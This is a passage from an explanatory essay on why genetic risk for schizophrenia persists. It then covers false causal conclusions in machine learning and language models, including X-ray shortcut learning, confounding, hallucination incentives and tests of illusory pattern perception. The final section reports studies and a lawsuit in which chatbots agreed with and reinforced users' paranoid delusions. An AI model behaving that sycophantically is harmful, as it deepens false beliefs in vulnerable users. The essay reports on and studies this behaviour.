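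Lawn, Sallis and colleagues (2019), in *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, tested the idea with genetic data from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. They used a method called Mendelian randomisation, which treats the variants that people inherit as a natural experiment. Since people receive their variants at conception, later events such as illness or divorce cannot have caused them. Lawn and colleagues took 101 variants linked to schizophrenia and estimated the effect of doubling a person's odds of the disorder:

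| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners | 0.165 more | 0.117 to 0.212 |
| Children | 0.003 more | −0.003 to 0.009 |

The average participant reported 5.8 partners, so the increase was about 3%. Lawn and colleagues concluded that liability to schizophrenia increases mating success but not fitness. Contraception could explain why more partners did not lead to more children, and the same variants might have produced more children before contraception existed. However, Lawn and colleagues also cite a link between genetic risk for schizophrenia and unprotected sex, so the variants may increase the number of partners through risk-taking rather than creativity or pattern-seeking. A separate analysis of effects across the whole genome found little evidence of a genetic correlation between schizophrenia and the number of partners.

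The evidence for a link with creativity is more consistent. Simon Kyaga and colleagues used Swedish records of 300,000 people with severe mental disorders and found that healthy siblings of people with schizophrenia were more likely than other people to have creative occupations, but the patients were not. This fits the idea that a mild liability to schizophrenia can be beneficial even though the illness is not, although siblings' similar upbringings may also contribute to the result.

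Genetic data reduce that problem. Robert Power and colleagues, in *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (2015), calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk. Icelanders with higher scores for schizophrenia were more likely to belong to an artistic society or have a creative profession, and the result held in other samples. But the scores accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation. That makes them almost useless for identifying artists, though a very small advantage could matter over hundreds of generations if it led to more children.

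*Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap* (2023) identified a group of genetic effects associated with both better language performance and a higher risk of several psychiatric disorders. Among 167,575 American veterans, people in creative occupations had higher scores for these effects, after correction for education. This category covered "arts, design, entertainment, sports and media", so it is a rough measure of creativity.

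In *The Puzzle of the Unbalanced Mind*, Nesse (2019) doubts that creativity explains much. Brilliant people with ill relatives are easy to remember because they fit the expected pattern, so part of the supposed link may be an illusory correlation. People with serious disorders may also take up creative work because they have trouble keeping other jobs. The genetic results are harder to dismiss on these grounds because most people with high scores never become ill, but they do not establish that creative people had more surviving children.

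### Nesse's cliff edge

Nesse looked for a different kind of trade-off after rereading the ornithologist David Lack, who had asked why birds don't lay more eggs. When food was unreliable, nests with two eggs produced more surviving young than nests with three. An extra egg can therefore help up to a certain number and be disastrous beyond it. Similarly, breeding racehorses for speed has made their leg bones longer and lighter, but more likely to break.

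Nesse (2004), in *Cliff-edged fitness functions and the persistence of schizophrenia*, proposed that selection for social cognition had pushed human minds close to such a cliff edge. His 2019 article gave an example that amounts to apophenia: attributing meaning to other people's tiny gestures may be increasingly useful up to a point, beyond which it collapses into lasting paranoia.

Suppose that people have 1.33% more children for every standard deviation of some trait, up to an edge 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The 1% of people beyond the edge become ill and have half as many children. If the population's average moved while the edge stayed in the same place, average fitness would change as follows:

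| Average trait, in standard deviations from its present value | People beyond the edge | Effect of the trait | Effect of illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | −0.7% | −0.1% | −0.8% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

Selection would keep the average at 0, although 1% of people would be ill at that average. An individual does best just below the edge, but parents cannot pass on a trait exactly, and many children of parents near the edge would fall beyond it. *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* (2012) makes the same distinction for any trait with a lopsided fitness curve. Selection acts on the average success of everyone with a given set of genes, so the most common value of the trait should fall short of the value that is best for an individual.

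The necessary benefit follows from the normal curve. At the best average, a small increase in the trait must gain as much for everyone as it loses by pushing more people over the edge:

benefit per standard deviation = loss from illness × height of the normal curve at the edge = 0.5 × 0.0267 = 0.0133.

Mitteroecker and Merola (2024) published the first mathematical version of Nesse's idea in *The cliff edge model of the evolution of schizophrenia*. According to Aftab, they obtained a selection strength of 0.0135, less than a tenth of the average that biologists have measured for other animal traits.

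A benefit this small is very hard to detect. Patients' unaffected siblings should have a liability almost one standard deviation above average, so the model predicts that they will have only about 1.2% more children than other people. They would need to have 43% more to make up for patients' missing children alone. The smaller increase is enough in the model because everyone below the edge shares the benefit. The Swedish sisters fit this prediction, but the brothers, who had 3% fewer children, do not.

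The UK Biobank result on number of children is also less damaging to the model than it seems. Doubling a person's odds of schizophrenia corresponds to an increase in liability of about a quarter of a standard deviation, for which the model predicts about 0.006 extra children. The confidence interval that Lawn and colleagues reported includes both this value and zero. In another study, described by Aftab, Valentina Escott-Price and colleagues found that people with higher polygenic scores had very slightly more children, especially if they were women. Escott-Price thought the effect was too small to explain why schizophrenia persists, but Mitteroecker and Merola argued that it was about the size their model requires.

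Their model also predicts that most variants behind the recent evolution of schizophrenia raise a person's odds of the disorder by 14% to 69%. Aftab considers this consistent with genome studies, but most of the common variants that researchers have found raise the odds by less than 10%.

### What would the edge be?

The mathematics does not identify the trait, and pattern-seeking is a doubtful candidate. The smoke detector principle works because false alarms do little harm, so fitness drops steeply when there are too few alarms but should decline only gently when there are too many.

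The original argument about false alarms implies only that harm increases gradually as people see too many patterns. For the harm to increase sharply, something else has to happen. People might become so suspicious that they lose their friends and partners, or a false belief might start to produce its own evidence. Both are plausible, but they are additional assumptions about how delusions develop.

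Nesse himself has moved away from applying the cliff edge to schizophrenia, as Aftab explains in a later article, *The Evolutionary Genetics of Schizophrenia*. His reason, according to an unsigned comment on the article that he evidently wrote, is that the explanation needs a specific trait that rapidly increases fitness until fitness collapses, and he can't see one.

He now prefers an explanation he calls a "wrenching transition". Walking upright greatly benefited human ancestors but also made them prone to back pain and hernias, because selection had not yet adjusted the rest of the body. Coming to depend on language and culture may have disrupted older brain systems in a similar way. For example, a genetic variant that made speech more expressive could have spread even if it slightly disturbed how neurons move into place in the developing brain. Schizophrenia would then be a side effect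 of becoming human, and people at higher risk today need not have any advantage over other people.

### The contrast with autism

The biologist Bernard Crespi and the sociologist Christopher Badcock proposed that schizophrenia and autism are opposites. In their view, autistic people infer too little about what others think and intend, and people with psychosis infer too much, as when someone hears a hidden message in a stranger's cough.

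Crespi and Badcock based their argument on a conflict between genes from the two parents. Genes from the father spread more easily if they make a fetus grow larger by taking more of the mother's resources, since her later children may have a different father. Genes from the mother spread more easily if they save some of her resources for those children. Chemical tags switch off certain genes depending on which parent they came from, a process called genomic imprinting. Crespi and Badcock argued that too much influence from the father's genes raises the risk of autism, and too much from the mother's raises the risk of schizophrenia.

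The theory made the unusual prediction that heavier babies would have a higher risk of autism and lighter babies a higher risk of schizophrenia. Nesse reports that a study of millions of people in Denmark confirmed it. A confirmed prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented after the fact. But birth weight also depends on the mother's health and the length of the pregnancy, and these could affect the brain without any conflict between the mother's and father's genes.

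Other evidence suggests that autism and schizophrenia overlap. In the Swedish study, autistic men and women had fertility ratios of 0.25 and 0.48, almost the same as those of people with schizophrenia, and autistic people's brothers also had fewer children. Power and colleagues point out that the two conditions could have a similar cause or be opposite extremes of one trait. Rare mutations that contribute to autism and to schizophrenia also tend to occur in the same kinds of genes, where damaging mutations seldom persist. The theory can accommodate this if changes to the same genes can have opposite effects.

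Even if Crespi and Badcock are right, their theory supports a different fitness curve from Nesse's. If people do best with a moderate tendency to infer what others intend, fitness falls toward autism on one side and psychosis on the other. Selection would then tend to reduce the variation on both sides, so something else would have to keep creating it.

### New mutations

In 2006 the behavioural geneticist Matthew Keller and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that mutation creates this genetic variation. Harmful variants keep appearing, and selection takes time to remove them. If a damaging mutation arises in a fraction μ of the copies of a gene that parents pass on, and carriers have a fraction s fewer children, the mutated copies settle at a frequency of about μ/s.

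Suppose μ is 1 in 100,000 and s is one half. Mutated copies then settle at 1 in 50,000 copies of the gene, and because each person has two copies, about 1 person in 25,000 is a carrier. If every carrier became ill, it would take 250 such genes to explain a disorder that affects 1% of people. If only a fifth of carriers became ill, but all carriers had half as many children, it would take 1,250.

*Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* (2023) describes evidence for part of this account. Some people with schizophrenia have large deletions or duplications of DNA that greatly increase the risk of the disorder. These are more common than expected for such harmful changes because they occur in unstable parts of the genome, where new ones keep arising. Each damaging change to a single gene is extremely rare, but many genes can acquire one. Children of older fathers, who pass on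 more new mutations, also have a higher risk of schizophrenia, although this might be because men prone to the disorder become fathers later.

Rare mutations cannot be the whole explanation, because common variants account for a third to a half of the genetic variation in risk. A variant that much of the population carries must be old, so selection has had many generations to remove it.

### Why common variants survive

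In *Common schizophrenia alleles are enriched in mutation-intolerant genes*, Pardiñas, Holmans and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of 40,675 people with schizophrenia and 64,643 people without it, and found 145 regions linked to the disorder. They then looked for signs of how selection had acted on the risk variants by testing whether these were concentrated in parts of the genome with a particular evolutionary history.

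On the measure of positive selection that gave the clearest result, variants that had spread because they were useful contributed less than half as much to schizophrenia risk as their number would predict. Two other measures of positive selection had no detectable relationship with risk, and neither did signs of inheritance from Neanderthals. But variants in the 2% of the genome with the strongest background selection contributed 1.8 times as much as expected.

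When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the DNA around it, a side effect called background selection. Fewer ancestors then contribute to that part of the genome, so chance has more influence on which variants become common there, as it would in a smaller population.

Suppose a variant raises a person's risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 1.03%. If the illness halves the number of children a person has, carriers lose only 0.015% of their expected children. As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection when the disadvantage is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. With N at 10,000, a common estimate for humans, the threshold is 0.005%, so selection should slowly remove the variant. In a region of the genome where background selection has reduced N by 75%, the threshold rises to 0.02%, and the variant could become common by chance.

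Pardiñas and colleagues found no such pattern for Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes or neuroticism, which have little effect on how many children people have. They concluded that their results challenge the idea that risk variants spread because they were beneficial.

Liu and colleagues, like Pardiñas and colleagues, found signs that selection has been removing schizophrenia risk variants. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. In Scientific American's *It's No Delusion*, the geneticist Steve Dorus discussed a report that evolution might have favoured some genes related to the disorder, and in 2016 Srinivasan and colleagues linked risk variants to changes in humans since the split from Neanderthals.

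*Recent natural selection conferred protection against schizophrenia by non-antagonistic pleiotropy* (González-Peñas, De Hoyos and colleagues, 2023) found that selection over the past 100,000 years or so had favoured newer variants that protect against schizophrenia. The genes involved had less to do with the brain than other schizophrenia genes did. The variants may therefore have spread because they helped some other part of the body, and lowered the risk of schizophrenia only as a side effect. If so, these beneficial variants reduced the risk, whereas the pattern-seeking explanation requires beneficial variants to increase it.

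None of this refutes the cliff-edge model, which predicts that variants will be almost neutral or slightly harmful once a population reaches the best average. Mutation and chance alone would be expected to produce the same pattern. The model differs from that explanation mainly in predicting that risk variants were useful in the past, and the evidence for that has not held up well. However, tests for positive selection work best on variants that spread quickly, and could miss thousands of tiny benefits. A review that Aftab quotes concludes that mutation, selection and chance are the more general explanation, but that balancing selection may still operate on some variants.

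### Larger studies and the missing trait

In 2022 Vassily Trubetskoy and colleagues published a larger study of common variants, with about 77,000 patients. According to *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (April 2026), it linked 282 regions outside the sex chromosomes to schizophrenia. The regions overlap 1,715 genes, but the researchers identified only 101 credible causal genes that code for proteins, and found none in some regions. Studies of rare variants have added 29 genes with reasonably good evidence. Many of the genes from both kinds of study affect how neurons communicate, but that function is too general to show whether the variants affect pattern-seeking, language or something else.

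A single score for genetic risk may also combine effects that differ. Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues (2026), in *Splitting schizophrenia*, separated the genetic risk into components and found that they related differently to cognition and education. If one component had a benefit and another did not, a study that added them together could find almost no benefit. A hidden advantage therefore remains possible, but researchers would have to say in advance which component carries it.

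These genome studies recorded diagnoses, numbers of children and sexual partners, occupations and school performance, but none tested people for false alarms or causal illusions. The nearest evidence is the link Schmack and colleagues found between genetic differences in dopamine and unfounded beliefs. But they measured beliefs with questionnaires and examined only one gene, COMT, rather than overall genetic risk for schizophrenia.

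*Relationship between polygenic risk scores and symptom dimensions of schizophrenia and schizotypy* (2023) examined families with several affected members. Among relatives who had been psychotic, higher genetic risk was associated with more severe negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, and more severe disorganised symptoms, such as muddled thinking. Among relatives who had not been psychotic, higher genetic risk was associated with negative symptoms. People can have either kind of symptom without seeing false patterns, so genetic risk for schizophrenia may not be mainly a risk of apophenia.

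A direct test would need a very large sample. Suppose genetic risk correlates at 0.1 with positive schizotypy, positive schizotypy correlates at 0.2 with false alarms, and genetic risk affects false alarms in no other way. The correlation between genetic risk and false alarms would then be only 0.02, and researchers would need about 20,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also have to record misses to find out whether people at higher genetic risk notice more real patterns or only report more false ones.

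## False causal conclusions in machine learning systems

A machine learning system is a program that adjusts its own settings to fit a set of examples. Such systems often come to rely on spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the outcome in the examples but neither causes it nor results from it. Researchers can examine the examples to look for these correlations, whereas they can rarely find out which experiences gave a person a false belief.

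### An X-ray system that recognised hospitals

John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients. The odds of pneumonia were therefore about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image, based on its source alone. The network could identify an image's source almost perfectly, apparently using the small metal markers that technicians place to label left and right.

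Nothing in the training discouraged the network from using markers typical of Mount Sinai. During training, a network makes a prediction for each example, compares it with the right answer and changes its settings in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the simplest networks, this is the same calculation as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A hospital marker reduces the error just as a shadow on the lung does, so training increases the weight given to both.

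One can measure how well the network learned by how often it rates an X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than one without. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Network, on new X-rays from the same two institutions | 93% |
| Knowing only which institution an X-ray came from | 86% |
| Network, on X-rays from Indiana University | 82% |

The network did better than chance in Indiana, so it had learned something about lungs. But anyone who tested it only at the first two institutions would have greatly overestimated its performance.

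The contingency between hospital and pneumonia was real, at about 33 percentage points, so this was not a causal illusion in the strict sense. Systems can also pick up pure coincidences, and the more features they consider, the more they will find, as with the 200 possible triggers of an illness. New examples from the same source will expose a coincidence, since it is unlikely to recur, but not the hospital marker, which recurs every time.

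### What observation leaves open

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

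Suppose, to simplify, that every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and nobody else does. At least two explanations then fit the same death rates:

| Patients | If asthma protects and intensive care does nothing | If asthma is dangerous and intensive care protects |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma, ordinary care | 10% die | 10% die |
| Asthma, intensive care | 5% die | 5% die |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 5% die | 20% die |

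The records contain only the first two kinds of patient, so a million more records would not help show which explanation is right. A system trained to predict deaths would be accurate under either explanation until a hospital used its predictions to send patients with asthma home. If the second explanation is right, the death rate among those patients would then rise from 5% to 20%.

An intervention can supply the missing row. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a treatment from intervening to give it. P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among people who happened to get treatment X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability if everybody were given the treatment. These probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a useless drug goes to 80 of 100 mild cases and 20 of 100 severe ones, and that 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones recover with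 or without it. Then 78 of the 100 treated patients will recover (72 + 6), but only 42 of the 100 untreated ones (18 + 24). The difference in recovery rates, ΔP, is correctly calculated as 0.36, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the drug works.

If doctors recorded how ill each patient was, an analyst can correct for it by calculating the recovery rate at each level of severity, Z, and then averaging over all the patients:

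P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The answer is also 0.6 without the drug, so the effect disappears. If nobody recorded severity, no calculation on these records can remove the error. Assigning the drug by coin toss would remove it even then, because the toss doesn't depend on how ill people are. But interventions have drawbacks, as the fisher's test of the coin did. Withholding intensive care from patients with asthma to learn what happens might kill some of them.

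### Do language models see patterns in noise?

Large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, have a partial way around this problem. Their training text includes reports of experiments, so they can repeat causal conclusions that people reached by intervening. This does not show whether they can draw the right conclusions from new evidence.

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, is about a year old. In one task, the models and people read about the behaviour of two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. Another task used good and bad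 news about two companies. In the third, they rated how closely two events were connected, such as a surge in a coworker's emails and a decision about a promotion, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain".

| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

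A preference for the larger group may be sensible, although Mai and colleagues count it as an illusory pattern. Someone who began by treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely would, after seeing the evidence, expect 67.9% good acts from the larger group and 66.7% from the smaller. The difference is tiny, but if nothing else separates the groups, that person should choose the larger one every time.

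In a more convincing follow-up test, the larger community had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the same calculation favoured the smaller community by 66.7% to 65.4%. GPT-5.2 still chose the larger one 69% of the time. It did take some account of proportions, since it usually chose the better community when both had the same number of acts. The larger number of good acts seems to have outweighed the small difference in rates, much as people in the drug task seem to count recoveries instead of comparing rates.

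The results for the stories about connected events were similar. GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection and 7.0 when there was direct evidence for one. It rated the ambiguous versions 6.2, much closer to its rating for direct evidence. The models' ratings were 24% higher than people's, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the difference to 11%.

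The wording of a question can also affect whether a model reports a false pattern. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models short series of whole numbers and asked them to explain the regularity. For random series, an average of only 27% of the answers were acceptable, meaning that they either gave a rule that fitted the numbers or called the series random. The best result was 52%, for OpenAI's o3, which also graded the answers. The request implied that there was a regularity to find, and when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, the average rose to 78%. The models' ability to detect a pattern presumably had not changed, so much of the original failure looks like the result of a low criterion for reporting one, caused by the wording of the question.

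### The contingency test

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the Batatrim task for three language models from 2024. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each with a list of 20 to 100 patients that showed who took a treatment and who recovered. The contingency between treatment and recovery was always zero. The models had to rate the treatment from 0 to 100 without adding any explanation.

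| Model | Median rating | Average rating | Answers of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | 76 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50 | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 45 | 33 | 20.5% |

The models rated invented treatments at least as highly as real ones, such as paracetamol for fever. Prior medical knowledge could reasonably justify high ratings for the real treatments, but it does not explain the result.

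Carro and colleagues did not test people for comparison. The people who judged Batatrim gave ratings that averaged about 43, and by that rough standard only GPT-4o-Mini did clearly worse than people, although the models had the advantage of seeing all the patients at once. The one-sided scale may also have inflated the ratings, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. They suggest letting models reason step by step in future tests. Writing out the four totals first might make the comparison easy.

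The only task with a published human figure for comparison gave a milder result. In an earlier paper with the same title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write headlines for 1,000 research summaries about absurd correlations. Between 17.5% and 35.4% of the headlines implied a cause, as in "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast". An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The comparison is limited because those press releases described real research, while some of the models' headlines may have been jokes.

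Models do better when someone tells them what causes what. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models problems in which two independent causes could each produce an effect. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other becomes less likely, because the first can already explain the effect. In an earlier experiment, 48 students made this adjustment only weakly and treated the causes as related even though they were told otherwise. Most of the models avoided both errors.

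But the models also tended to treat the stated causes as the only ones, while people allowed for unstated causes. The models' approach helps in a puzzle where all the causes are given, but it can lead to errors with medical records, which may leave out a cause such as intensive care.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026) gives some idea of how many false leads arise in practice. A language model queried eight programs that predict medical outcomes and proposed relationships that were not on a list of established ones.

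| Source of the proposals | Proposals | Held in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 601 | 68 (11%) |
| Conventional regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) |

Checking all the language model's proposals would be worthwhile only if finding a real relationship was worth at least nine times the effort of checking one proposal, compared with less than four times for the scan. The language model's larger number of successes is also misleading, because it often proposed the same relationship for several programs. Among proposals that had passed a further check, 19 distinct relationships from the language model held and 22 from the scan, including 16 proposed by both. A relationship that holds in new data may still be only a correlation.

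### Is this apophenia?

In signal detection theory, a high rating for a useless drug is a false alarm whether a person or a program gives it. Such a rating also fits Foster and Kokko's behavioural definition of superstition, though not obviously Kansala and colleagues' definition.

The comparison is weakest for the feeling of personal revelation that Conrad described. The X-ray network produced false positives through arithmetic on errors, which does not require a feeling of meaning. The tests of language models recorded choices and ratings, which would look the same whether or not the models had such a feeling. A machine's false positives can therefore show how a learning rule or a low criterion produces error, but they are poor evidence about why a patient finds a stranger's cough significant.

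The errors may also have different sources in models and in people. A language model learns from human writing, so it could reproduce a human habit of linking events without having faced the pressures, such as predation, that gave people the habit. But its training rewards some answers over others, so the balance between false alarms and misses matters there too.

### When a guess pays

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it can respond with a guess or with "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who train and choose models to do well on such tests will get models that guess.

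Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability q gains q − k(1 − q) on average by answering, and nothing by abstaining. It should answer when

q > k/(1 + k).

This is the rule for the rustling grass, pb > c, with c equal to k and b equal to 1 + k.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
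| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering. This only works if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 90% sure of every answer, right or wrong, will answer every question at any penalty below 9 points.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge in which a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, which include refusals and partial answers. In October 2026 this share was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, which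 the firm published in November 2026, gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures measure guessing, but a high figure does not always mean the model was wrong to guess. A model that answers 100 questions with an accurate confidence of 60% will get about 40 wrong, and under this scoring it was right to try. The figures also don't show how often a model's answers are wrong, because they leave out its correct answers. The scores that Artificial Analysis published imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. As with observers A and B, which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 is better only if a wrong answer loses less than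 about half of what a correct one gains, which might be true in a pub quiz but not when prescribing medicine.

### Chatbots and users' delusions

A chatbot can also support a false connection that its user has already made. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the neighbours are sending them coded messages, and asks a chatbot about one coincidence after another. If the person assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when the belief is true as when it is false, five agreements will raise their estimate to 24%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement was not evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 1%.

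*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested how readily eight language models agreed with users in 16 scripted conversations, each with a simulated user who became increasingly deluded. On a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (reinforcing it), the models averaged 0.91. They suggested help or otherwise tried to protect the user in only about a third of the replies where this was appropriate. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether the models' replies would make a real person's delusions worse.

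OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a large number of people, but the figure does not distinguish people the chatbot made worse from people who were already ill when they started using it.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs, including that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that names on soda cans were threats. Chat records can show what ChatGPT told him, but not whether he would have become as convinced or as dangerous without it. Testing that would require an intervention that nobody can now carry out.
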